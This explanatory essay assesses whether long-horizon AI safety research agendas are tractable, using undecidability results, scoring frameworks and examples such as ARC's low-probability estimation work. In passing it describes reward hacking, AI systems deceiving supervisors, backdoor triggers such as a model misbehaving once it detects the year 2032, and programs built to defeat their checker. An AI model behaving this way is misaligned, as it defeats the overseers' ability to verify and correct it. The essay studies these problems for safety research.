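# Judging long-horizon AI safety agendas and turning them into workable research

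## What long-horizon AI safety agendas are and why some guide no work

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent AI systems from doing serious unintended harm. Much of its technical work belongs to research agendas, which are programmes with a stated goal and a claim about how their work leads there. An agenda's end state is what would exist, or what people would know, if it succeeded. Some end states are close, such as a better test for one kind of dishonest answer. Others are very distant, such as a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, a complete account of what a large neural network computes, or a proof that a powerful system cannot do certain kinds of damage. When the end state is distant, a researcher can accept the goal and the argument for it and still not know what to work on.

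Most of these agendas concern alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces this worry, which is older than the field, to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. The intended purpose can range from the objective of a narrow task to broad human values that people dispute.

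Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network computes, and why, from its internals. It is needed because nobody writes the rules a network follows. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs score well, which produces a working system but no description of how it works. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. For example, an engineer might prove that a lift controller never opens the doors between floors. The proof covers every possible sequence of button presses, whereas a test covers only the sequences somebody tried. But the proof holds only to the extent that the engineer's model of the lift is accurate and the specification captures what people care about.

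A theory of change is the chain of steps by which research results are supposed to reduce risk. For interpretability, the chain might be that researchers find out how a network represents deception, a developer uses that finding to build a monitor, and the monitor catches a dangerous system before release. Even a good result at the first step doesn't reduce risk if no developer builds the monitor. Timelines are estimates of when AI of a given capability will arrive, and they imply how long researchers have to complete the chain.

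### Six agendas

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey by Arb Research, sorts the field into several dozen agendas. Arb acknowledges that it defines an agenda loosely, grouping work by similar methods, similar aims or merely a shared circle of collaborators. It spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so its estimates of full-time-equivalent staff are rough. Six agendas illustrate the range fairly well.

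The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, made agent foundations its focus in 2013, according to its mission and strategy update (MIRI, 2024). The aim is to understand formally what an agent needs in order to reason well and pursue a goal reliably, so that the designers of a smarter-than-human system would not have to rely on test results alone. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) compares this understanding to Claude Shannon's account of chess as a search through a tree of moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the idea of the tree it is hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program.

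In his natural abstraction agenda, John Wentworth studies which concepts many different minds would come to share if they learned in the same environment. His standard example is a gas, in which collisions between molecules quickly destroy almost all information about the starting state, so any observer who isn't omniscient ends up describing the gas by its energy, volume and number of molecules. According to *The Plan* (2023), if such a theory worked for AI systems, people could read a system's internal concepts, find a good target among them, and redirect the system's search towards it. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Natural abstractions* puts the agenda's staff at one to ten people.

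Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded and later redirected, aimed to prove properties of AI systems. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* groups it with other work on "guaranteed-safe AI". In this approach, an AI system produces code or a control system, with a quantitative guarantee that the product meets a formal safety specification, given a mathematical model of the world. In one version, a "gatekeeper" stands between users and a dangerous system and lets through only actions it can prove safe.

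Chris Olah, Lee Sharkey, David Bau and others are trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They split a network into interacting components, formally describe what each one computes, and intervene on the components to check the description. They want to end up with something like a circuit diagram, which researchers could use to predict how a model will behave in new situations and to change its goals safely. The reviewers estimate that 100 to 200 people work on this, making it by far the largest of the six agendas.

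The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on heuristic arguments, which are formal explanations of a neural network's behaviour that fall short of full proofs. ARC wants to automate the search for these explanations and use them to predict when an unfamiliar input will produce extreme behaviour. One to ten people work on this agenda.

OpenAI's Superalignment team, since dissolved, planned to build a roughly human-level AI researcher and have it do much of the remaining alignment research. This plan conflicts directly with MIRI's agenda. MIRI chose its problems partly because it thought delegating them to machines was unsafe.

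### From an ambition to a project

People use the word "agenda" for things of very different kinds, and ARC's work shows the differences well because it exists at every level.

The most general level is an ambition that AI systems should never do anything catastrophic, even in rare circumstances that nobody thought to test. Hardly anyone disagrees with this, but researchers can't work out what to do from it alone. ARC's agenda adds a claim about how to get there, which is that formal explanations of a network's behaviour could let people foresee a failure without first observing it. A plan then adds an order of work and a goalpost. According to the reviewers, ARC's goalpost is a method whose predictions about a network's outputs are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from random sampling.

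A project is a piece of work that can be finished. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, presented one under this plan. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million, and a tester tries a thousand inputs at random. The chance of seeing a failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1%, so the tester will almost always report a failure rate of zero. In a hundred million uses, the same model would misbehave about a hundred times. The rate may also rise sharply when conditions change. Hilton's example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton's team tested whether several methods that examine a model's internals could estimate such small probabilities where sampling cannot, using small language models of one to four layers. A newcomer could set up a version of this fairly quickly. They would choose a rare output, establish its true frequency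 with an enormous sample, give each method a far smaller budget, and compare the errors.

Each step down from the ambition to the project rules something out, and the project, unlike the ambition, can fail outright. But a good estimator for a four-layer model is still far from a warning about a full-size deceptive system, and only the agenda's argument connects the two. People go wrong when they treat an ambition, or an agenda with no plan under it, as if it already specified what to do.

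### How an agenda fails to guide work

If an agenda guides work, two competent readers should have overlapping ideas of what to do next. When the stated goal is just "alignment", they often do not. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) examine three concepts of alignment, each with its own research programme, and argue that a measure which promotes alignment under one may be counterproductive under another. They attribute this conflict to different beliefs about how AI would cause harm and to different values. They also ask researchers to distinguish the high-level ideal from the "alignment proxies" that experiments measure, which seems right, since two people can share the ideal and pick unrelated proxies.

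Narrower agendas have this problem too. In *The Plan*, his yearly update, John Wentworth (2025) reports one solid result, a piece of mathematics called natural latents. Roughly, a natural latent is information that can be recovered from many separate parts of a system and that accounts for what those parts reveal about one another. He calls the next result "wide open" and sees two ways forward: study physical systems to learn why certain summaries suit them, or train different networks on the same data and look for representations they share. One commenter thought he was generalising too fast from a few examples and recommended slow, detailed study of particular words. Another objected that the learning theory he relies on describes an idealised learner, and that the step-by-step local search used to train real networks still needs its own theory. Wentworth does name some fairly specific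 bottlenecks, such as how to generate a plausible fine-grained state of a system from its high-level summary, and he acknowledges that the work is exploratory. This may well be unavoidable in a young field, but a newcomer who read the whole exchange would have several candidate next steps and no agreed way to choose between them.

An agenda can also fail because no result would count against it. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that whether smarter-than-human systems came in ten years or in a hundred, people would be better able to design safe ones if they understood the solutions to the agenda's problems. That may be true, but a solved problem supports the claim, and an unsolved one suggests only that the problem is hard and deserves more effort. A proposed answer to an individual problem could still be shown to be wrong. One such problem is how to formally define the task of learning about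 the world for an agent that is part of that world. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the page that collects the agenda and its supporting papers, expresses the hope that such problems would guide researchers who wanted to start early. The agenda's weak point was the connection between solving these problems and being able to design safe systems, because it didn't specify what rate of progress would be too slow.

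MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 because progress was too slow. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) concludes that this research, its own and the wider field's, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". That conclusion judges the pace of research against timelines, which the 2014 claim had set aside. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) leaves out agent foundations for a related reason. The team is not yet confident that the work will add value, but would take it up given sufficient evidence. An agenda's supporters can hardly provide that evidence until they have decided what it would look like.

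Other aims are so broad that they justify every task. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches agendas to thirteen core problems from a 2023 list by David "davidad" Dalrymple. Twenty-nine agendas address the problem that goals learned in training may generalise wrongly to new situations, and twenty-six address the problem that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors. None addresses the problem that a plan good enough to solve alignment may be too complex for people to check. The matching is the reviewers' best guess, and a hard problem may deserve twenty-nine agendas. But a researcher who defends her agenda by saying that it addresses misgeneralisation has given no reason to prefer it to the other twenty-eight. Wentworth does better because he holds that most work called interpretability has little bearing on his question, which gives someone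 working with him grounds for turning a task down.

### Lists of concrete problems

One remedy is to list specific problems instead of stating an aim. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) did this for Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's philosophical worries about superintelligence. The 2016 paper named five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a loophole), oversight that keeps up with more capable systems, safe exploration during learning, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training.

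Anthropic's 2025 list, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, answers a question that other researchers often asked its authors: what can people work on today that AI developers will find useful for the safety of future systems? Its headings include evaluating capabilities and alignment, understanding what a model is "thinking", AI control (safeguards meant to hold even if the system is trying to cause harm), scalable oversight and adversarial robustness.

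The entries on oversight start from the ambition that people should be able to supervise systems more capable than themselves. One entry turns this into an experiment called weak-to-strong generalization, in which a researcher trains a strong model on labels from a weak one, then scores the strong model against correct answers that were held back. In 2023 Burns and colleagues did this with GPT-2 as the supervisor of the far more capable GPT-4. The researcher can see from the score whether the strong model copied its supervisor's mistakes or surpassed its supervisor.

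Another entry deals with a reward signal R that differs systematically from the true signal R*. A model that can predict the difference R − R* can learn to exploit it, as a student may learn which wrong answers a less able teacher will mark as right. Anthropic proposes testbeds that start from a known R*, so that researchers can see how close an improved signal comes to it. In both cases, a newcomer can identify the next piece of work and what result would count as progress.

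The trade-off is that the list describes no end state, and nobody claims that finishing every item would make a powerful system safe. Anthropic calls the list a "tasting menu" and says it is neither comprehensive nor a set of directions in which the company is coordinating or supporting work. Some items are also less concrete than others. Anthropic concedes that some of the questions about how a model would behave in unforeseen conditions are vague or ill-defined, although decisions about deployment might depend on them.

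Interpretability researchers face the same choice. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists both full reverse-engineering and a "pragmatic" school of perhaps 30 to 60 people who apply lightweight tools to specific safety problems and use proxy tasks for feedback. By its own account, the review mostly covers problems that someone could already write a paper on, and a list of concrete problems will tend to favor them too.

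### Tractable and actionable

Soares and Fallenstein called a problem tractable if it was "concrete" and allowed "immediate progress". This definition combines two properties, and a problem can have one without the other. An agenda or problem is tractable if we can expect added effort to produce real progress in the time available. It is actionable if it is specific enough that a competent newcomer could name the next piece of work and say what result would count as progress.

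Machine unlearning, another item on Anthropic's list, is actionable because it has a clear, testable goal. A model that has learned something dangerous should behave almost exactly like one that never saw the material, even after further training designed to bring the knowledge back. Anthropic describes the problem as largely unsolved, because people can still extract the supposedly forgotten information fairly easily. Anthropic suspects that there is ample room for progress and may be right, but that is a separate claim about tractability, which a precise test for success cannot establish.

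Natural abstraction may be the opposite case. Wentworth has a real result in natural latents, and his record suggests that more years of his own work might well produce another. This is much less useful to a newcomer who wants to help, since Wentworth himself does not know what the next tractable step will look like.

Any long-horizon agenda raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether it can make progress, meaning that more people or money would bring its end state nearer in the time that remains. The second is what someone who has just joined should work on first.

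## What makes an agenda tractable

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives two signs that a problem is tractable: it has a measurable benchmark, and researchers are improving their scores on it. These signs work well for a problem such as anomaly detection, where a system has to flag inputs unlike those it trained on and anyone can score two detectors on the same data. They are less useful for a distant goal such as a theory of agents, which nobody can benchmark until it exists, so someone judging a long-horizon agenda has to ask less direct questions.

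### The questions MTAIR had to ask

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The team started from a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, reviewed the literature, consulted experts, and built software that could incorporate probability estimates. To add research agendas to the model, they needed answers to four groups of questions:

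- What would success look like, how would it reduce risk, and which parts of the alignment problem would it address?
- What does the agenda assume about how AI will develop, and does it depend on one type of AI system?
- How long will the research take, and how much does that depend on extra money or other people's support?
- What will the work achieve if it only partly succeeds, and what side effects could it have on AI capabilities or on other agendas?

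The team often couldn't find the answers. Their most detailed attempt was a model of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a proposal in which a person works with many copies of an AI assistant and developers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole group. In the model, IDA was workable only if three conditions held. The research had to finish before anyone built AI that could do almost all economically relevant work. The resulting systems had to compete with others on training cost, running cost and capability. And any system that scored perfectly on the training objective had to have the intentions its overseers wanted. The team still didn't know how to represent partial success or how long the research would take. They were also unsure how IDA fitted into a full solution, because it seemed to offer a good training objective but no assurance that a system would adopt that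 objective as its own.

MIRI's work on agent foundations was even harder to model, because the people debating its value disagreed about what the debate was about. The team used a placeholder that covered little more than whether the research was possible, how difficult it was, and whether it would finish in time. Interpretability caused a different problem, because it could support several other agendas but the model gave each agenda a separate path to success. Some of these gaps existed because the model was unfinished, and others because the agendas' supporters had not published a clear account of how their work would reduce risk.

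### Six tests

The MTAIR questions leave out two things an assessor needs to know: whether the goal is possible at all, and how anyone would find out that the work was failing. With those added, an agenda faces six tests:

1. It has a defined end state.
2. Nothing known rules that end state out.
3. The work produces results before the end.
4. Partial success is worth something.
5. Researchers would notice failure in time.
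6. Somebody could use the output, and would.

Researchers have to define a goal before they can look for a proof that it is impossible, and it makes sense to look for that proof before planning milestones, because milestones towards an impossible goal are of little use.

An agenda has a defined end state if people who disagree about its merits could agree on whether it had succeeded. The definition can be loose and non-mathematical but still usable, like MTAIR's criterion for IDA, which was a clear, vetted procedure for aligning the intentions of an actual highly capable system. An agenda fails this test if people can decide only afterwards what it was aiming at. Gerrit Großmann gives an example in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Suppose an AI system in the year 2000 had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its users would reasonably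 have called it aligned. If transformers later caused severe harm, someone judging by consequences could call the same act misaligned. Großmann recommends fixing the target in advance, as negligence law does when it judges an act by what people could have known at the time.

An agenda to build a perpetual motion machine has a clear end state but fails the second test, because physics rules it out. Critics cite theorems from computer science to argue that the end states of alignment agendas are also impossible, but those theorems hold only under certain conditions, and an assessor has to check whether the agenda meets them.

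Early results count for the third test when they would have been unlikely if the approach were wrong. The MTAIR team illustrated a useful statement of an agenda with an invented example that had a 5% chance of producing a workable procedure within five years and a 10% chance within twenty. A funder who saw no procedure after five years would learn very little, because that outcome was 95% likely under the agenda's own forecast, so she would need smaller results in the meantime. A rising safety score can also mislead. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a team could improve its safety score just by training a better classifier. They ask researchers to report general capability alongside the safety measure.

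An assessor can judge whether partial success is worth something by asking what would be gained if the work stopped halfway. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine cuts failures by a factor of ten, so a team that hoped for five nines and reached three has still done a lot of good. A team that has proved nine of the ten steps in a safety proof has no guarantee, though other researchers may be able to use those steps. Hendrycks and Mazeika also value research that identifies dead ends, since it saves others from pursuing them.

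The fifth test is demanding because safety claims are mostly about things that should never happen. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research must show what nobody can make a system do, whereas mainstream AI research shows what a system can do. It recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, meaning tests that would probably refute it if it were false. On this view, when a system scores 99.9% on a benchmark, the 0.1% of cases it fails are the informative ones.

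An agenda is tractable if its researchers can say in advance what result would show that the approach was failing, and if that result could arrive before anyone relied on the output. A technique for preventing deception does badly by this standard if it can fail only in systems clever enough to deceive their testers. One researcher who responded to MTAIR's request for short agenda statements hoped either to find a reliable way to set the motivations of a brain-like AI or to establish that none exists. When asked how to establish that none exists, the researcher knew of no method except to keep looking for one and failing. That answer is honest and probably common, but it doesn't specify when to stop looking.

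The sixth test is whether developers would adopt the method if it worked. If a safety technique doubles a system's running cost, or suits a type of AI that nobody builds, good results will not reduce risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore count making safety features cheaper as progress in itself. They also cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development, so developers may be unable to use a method that arrives late.

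### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop (the "halting problem"). In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states Rice's theorem roughly as follows. Number all possible programs, and let φₓ be the function that program x computes, meaning the output it gives for each input on which it stops. Let P be a set of such functions that contains at least one and leaves out at least one. Then no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether φₓ is in P. If P is the set of safe behaviours, no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones.

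No perfect checker can exist for the safety property that a program never sends the command "open valve". For any program M and input i, we could write a new program that runs M on i and then, if M stops, sends "open valve". The new program is safe exactly when M never stops on i, so a perfect checker would let us find out whether M stops. Turing proved that no method can do this for every M and i. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe a variant in which a hostile program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker concluded.

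The theorem concerns what a program does, not how it is written. Gumbau Mezquita notes that a checker can easily decide a property like "has at most 100 states", but that this helps little because safety depends on behaviour. It does, but a fact about the code can sometimes settle a question about behaviour. For example, a program with no means of sending any command will never send "open valve", and a checker can confirm this without solving the halting problem.

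### Hardness results for neural networks

Rice's theorem depends on programs that may run forever, but an ordinary feedforward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers and always finishes. Melo and colleagues point out that if the input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. The obstacle is then the amount of computation, since 266 bits, or about 33 characters of text, already allow more possible inputs than the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

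A better checker would use the network's structure. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Once the checker fixes which units are passing numbers on, the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But n units can produce up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, and the checker may have to check many of them.

Großmann cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, anyone who has a bad input can quickly confirm that it is bad, but no known method can quickly find one, or show that none exists, for every network. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Großmann also cites Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), who show that verification is even harder for an idealised transformer in which each attention step picks out a single position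 in the text. Verifying simple properties of these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory a checker needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) shows that deciding whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property over all possible inputs is NP-hard for feedforward networks and undecidable for designs that can run arbitrary programs.

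### Großmann's three claims

Großmann uses these results to argue more broadly that alignment is ill-defined, that nobody can solve it in general, and that solving it would not be enough.

Großmann argues that alignment is ill-defined for three reasons. People disagree about what the target should be. Even when they agree, it is hard to find out what people want and what an action will lead to. The target also changes, partly because AI systems change the values that people later use to judge them. Gabriel and Keeling's answer is to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process instead of with any fixed list of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but says that the difficulty then becomes defining a fair process. His argument is a strong objection to "human values" as an end state, but a much weaker one to a narrow target such as his own proposal, restricting an agent to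 approved actions.

The claim that alignment is unsolvable rests only partly on the hardness theorems. Großmann adds that monitoring has gaps, since researchers have constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Training has gaps too, because it optimises a stand-in for what people want, and in one experiment harder optimisation first improved the true score and then lowered it. Rare failures also add up over millions of uses, as in Hilton's example. These findings describe particular constructions and current methods, so better methods could weaken them. Großmann grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and that the theorems don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but he rejects a general guarantee for systems in open-ended use.

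His third claim is that aligned systems can still cause harm together. In one study he cites, groups of agents built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution met business goals more effectively than single agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that no such study established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim, that safety training doesn't automatically carry over from one agent to a group. Even if aligning individual systems isn't enough to prevent harm, work on it can still be tractable, just as engineers could improve seat belts without preventing every road death. His claim matters more for an agenda's theory of change, which may depend on institutions that nobody in the agenda is working on.

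### The "Alignment Trap"

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and calls perfect safety through machine learning logically impossible. The paper opens with the paradox that people use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for acting well in the world, yet they would need a complete rule to produce the examples that teach it. Yao argues this because he thinks the set of examples would have to be comprehensive. But networks learn to recognise cats from a limited sample, even though nobody can write down the rules for doing so. The paradox does show that examples alone give no guarantee about cases outside the sample.

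Yao then offers five "pillars of impossibility". Safe policies (a policy is a rule that assigns an output to each input) make up a vanishingly small share of all possible policies. Checking a policy is computationally intractable. Disasters are too rare to provide enough examples to learn from. The rules of safety contain more information than a network can hold. Finally, training for capability works against safety.

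Ordinary data rarely includes a one-in-a-million disaster, but an engineer can still simulate the disaster or add a rule against it.

In the pillar about checking, Yao gives a correct proof but misinterprets it. Yao takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a policy that is safe on an input exactly when the formula is true for it. Deciding whether the policy is perfectly safe therefore means deciding whether the formula is always true, which is a famously hard problem. If the formula is false even once, the policy's error rate is at least 2⁻ᵐ, so the proof applies only when the permitted error rate is smaller than 2⁻ᵐ. Yao says that a realistic requirement, such as one error in a billion, falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But one in a billion is smaller than 2⁻ᵐ only when m is 29 or less, and a computer can then try every input, since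 there are at most 537 million. When m is larger, the proof no longer applies to this requirement, and a tester could check it by sampling a few billion inputs, which takes a lot of computation but is feasible. The main weakness of sampling is that it covers only the mix of inputs the tester drew from, and an attacker can choose others.

The claim that safe policies are vanishingly rare has a deeper problem. Yao defines a network as safe if its safety margin is at least ε, and notes that the margin changes smoothly with the weights. A network with a margin comfortably above ε therefore stays safe when its weights change slightly, so it lies within a region of safe networks. Yao's proof relies on the claim that a small change can always push the margin below ε, which is false for such a network. Yao's own simulation is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. Of 50,000 simple policies drawn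 at random, 186 (0.372%) fell below the hazard threshold. The simulation used a looser standard of safety than the theorem, but a set with no volume would have produced none. Yao also assumes that the safe set is extremely thin when arguing that training will never reach it.

Even if Yao had established rarity, it would prove little. Addition is only one of all the functions that take two numbers and return a third, but engineers easily build adding machines because they don't choose functions at random.

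Yao ends with three options: limiting capability so that verification stays feasible, accepting risk that nobody can verify, or developing new methods that make systems safe by construction. Advocates of "guaranteed-safe AI" already propose combining limited capability with safety by construction, so they could accept much of Yao's argument and continue their work.

### From a worst-case result to a hopeless agenda

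Verified compilers show that a problem can be undecidable in general and still be solvable in a specific case. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a machine can run. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is a correct compiler. Yet CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces behave as the original program specifies. Its developers only had to prove this for one program, which they wrote together with its proof and designed to make the proof possible.

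Problems that are formally hard often have useful practical tools. Großmann lists model checking among the hard problems because testing a design against a specification in a standard temporal logic is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists think makes it harder than any problem in NP. But Yao acknowledges that engineers have used model checking successfully on hardware and software for decades. The 2017 paper that proved ReLU verification NP-complete also introduced Reluplex, a tool for verifying ReLU networks, which Yao describes as promising for specific, bounded problems.

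Melo and colleagues draw the same lesson for AI in the published version of their paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They propose building systems from components with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. Their 2024 preprint includes a very simple example, in which a "judge" program checks each output of a network and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Every output of the combined system therefore satisfies the judge, whatever the network produces. But the guarantee depends on how well the judge is defined, and they concede that defining it is the main difficulty. The guarantee can also fail when someone runs the network in a loop as an agent, because the loop may never end and the judge checks only one output at a time. They suggest a hard limit on the number of steps.

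Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker can verify one fixed system at one moment, but objects that a truly general AI would rewrite itself. Rice's theorem then applies again, so no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. A developer could respond by letting the system make only changes that come with a proof of safety. A checker that enforces this rule never approves an unsafe change, but it also rejects many safe ones that it can't prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts this kind of restriction as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness, which seems fair. The size of the sacrifice depends on the particular design, and Rice's theorem doesn't determine it.

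Yao defends worst-case reasoning on different grounds. A powerful optimiser will look for the edge cases that its testers missed, so testers should plan for the worst. This is a good reason to want guarantees that cover every input. But the hardness theorems are about the worst network, not the worst input, and show that some networks are extremely hard to check. Whether an agenda must deal with those networks depends on who picks the network.

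CompCert's developers chose a program that suited their proof, whereas most AI developers use whatever network comes out of training. Training doesn't favour networks that are easy to check. Yao argues that, in the worst case, a policy could contain a hidden trigger as hard to find as a cryptographic key. The compiler example therefore supports agendas for building systems designed to be verified much more than agendas for certifying an ordinary trained model afterwards.

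### What impossibility results do rule out

No agenda can deliver a checker that accepts any AI system, always gives an answer, and is always right, so an agenda with that goal should change it. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations alone cannot certify a system over an unlimited range of inputs.

Spreading oversight evenly also looks like a poor plan. Nayebi (2026) shows in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* that when the task space is large enough and samples are finite, overseers will systematically miss rare high-loss states, so some reward hacking is inevitable. Nayebi concludes that overseers should concentrate on the safety-critical parts of the space, and also gives algorithms that achieve alignment in the settings the paper studies.

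An assessor can therefore ask a team which condition of the theorem their agenda drops. A team might restrict the systems they check, as CompCert's developers did, or restrict the inputs to messages in a fixed format. ARC drops the demand for proof and settles for explanations that predict better than sampling. Safeguarded AI made its guarantees conditional on a model of the world, which Großmann regards as a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. If a team can't name the condition they drop, they may be attempting something the theorem rules out.

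### Scoring two goals

The tests sharply separate very broad goals from very narrow ones. The table compares one of each, and the Safeguarded AI programme also took up a goal like the narrow one. A firewall is a program that inspects network traffic, which travels in small units called packets. A malformed packet breaks the format rules, for instance by stating a length that doesn't match its contents.

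| Test | "Align AI with human values" | "Prove that this firewall drops every malformed packet" |
|---|---|---|
| Defined end state | Fails. People disagree about the values, and the values change. | Passes, once the team writes down which packets count as malformed. |
| Nothing known rules it out | Unclear. A guarantee for every possible AI system is impossible, but the goal is too vague to show whether it needs one. | Passes. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a proof about one chosen program. |
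| Results before the end | Partly passes. Researchers can measure stand-ins, such as people's ratings of answers, but not the distance left to go. | Passes. The team can prove the property for one type of packet at a time. |
| Value of partial success | Partly passes. Fewer harmful answers help users, but one rare failure could still be catastrophic. | Passes. A proof for one type of packet is useful without the others. |
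| Failure noticed in time | Fails where it matters most. A system may behave well in every test and badly afterwards. | Passes. Software rejects a faulty proof, and a single malformed packet that gets through refutes the claim. |
| Output that people could and would use | Partly passes. Developers already use training methods that improve ratings, but nobody could tell when the job was complete. | Passes, if the firewall is fast enough for its network. |

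A team can make a broad goal score better on the six tests by narrowing it. For example, "This agent takes only actions on an approved list" would pass most of them. But the narrower goal leaves out much of what people cared about in the original, and none of the tests measures that loss.

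## Estimating what extra effort would achieve in the time available

An agenda that passes the six tests can make progress. A funder also needs to know how much progress another researcher would add, and whether that progress would come before anyone needed the result.

### The three-factor formula

Grant-makers often break this estimate into importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker, created the framework. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from an organisation that advises people on careers, gives each factor a precise definition:

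- Importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person. Suppose that solving each 1% of a problem does 10 units of good, that a 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of the problem, and that 200 people already work on it. One more person increases resources by 0.5% and so does 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 units of good. If only 20 people already worked on it, one more would increase resources by 5% and do 5 units of good.

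This arithmetic favours small agendas such as ARC's over the much larger effort on full reverse-engineering, but only if the two are equally important and tractable. 80,000 Hours warns that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for it. For example, ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, but few institutes study how to prevent it, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard.

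80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a tenfold increase. A tractability score of 8 means that doubling the effort would solve the whole problem, a 6 means it would solve a tenth, and a 4 means a hundredth. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem scores the same as solving 10% of it for certain. Tractability is usually the hardest factor to score because the assessor has to predict the future. For problems that need new techniques, 80,000 Hours relies on judgement calls, ideally from a survey of experts.

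### Scores for research directions

In 2022, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside rated twelve AI safety research directions from one to three dots on each factor. The table shows six of the directions.

| Direction | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Reason for the tractability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency (roughly, interpretability) | 3 | 1 | 1 | The field had missed its own goals, such as finding functions that somebody else had planted in a model. |
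| Trojans (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) | 3 | 2 | 2 | Benchmarks were emerging and much easy work remained, but the problem is broad. |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause mistakes) | 3 | 1 | 2 | Projects were ready to start, and progress was slow but real. |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | Research was at an early stage, with some initial progress. |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 | It was especially hard to do meaningful research on many agents that each make a series of decisions. |
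| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 | It applies existing methods and may need no new fundamental research. |

The reasons are more useful than the numbers, because nobody has defined how much a dot is worth. If we multiply the dots, cyberdefence scores 18 and transparency scores 3, so cyberdefence is six times better. If each extra dot instead means a tenfold increase, as two extra points do on 80,000 Hours' scale, cyberdefence is a thousand times better, because it has three more dots in total.

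Scores also depend on how broadly the assessor defines a problem. 80,000 Hours notes that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", since malaria is an especially promising part of global health. Transparency is similarly a broader problem than Trojans. Hendrycks and Woodside list the objection that researchers who care about hidden behaviour could study how to detect it directly instead of trying to understand the whole model. An assessor who defined transparency more narrowly, as a way of finding Trojans, might well give it a second dot for tractability.

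Multiplying averages can mislead too. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, a project has a 50% chance of solving it, but developers would have solved it anyway, so success is worth only 1 unit. If it is hard, the project has a 0.1% chance, but success is worth 1,000 units. The average value of success is about 500 and the average chance is about 25%, which multiply to 125. The correct expected value is 0.5 × (1 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (1,000 × 0.001) = 0.75. Multiplying the averages gives far too high a figure because the project is most likely to succeed when success matters least.

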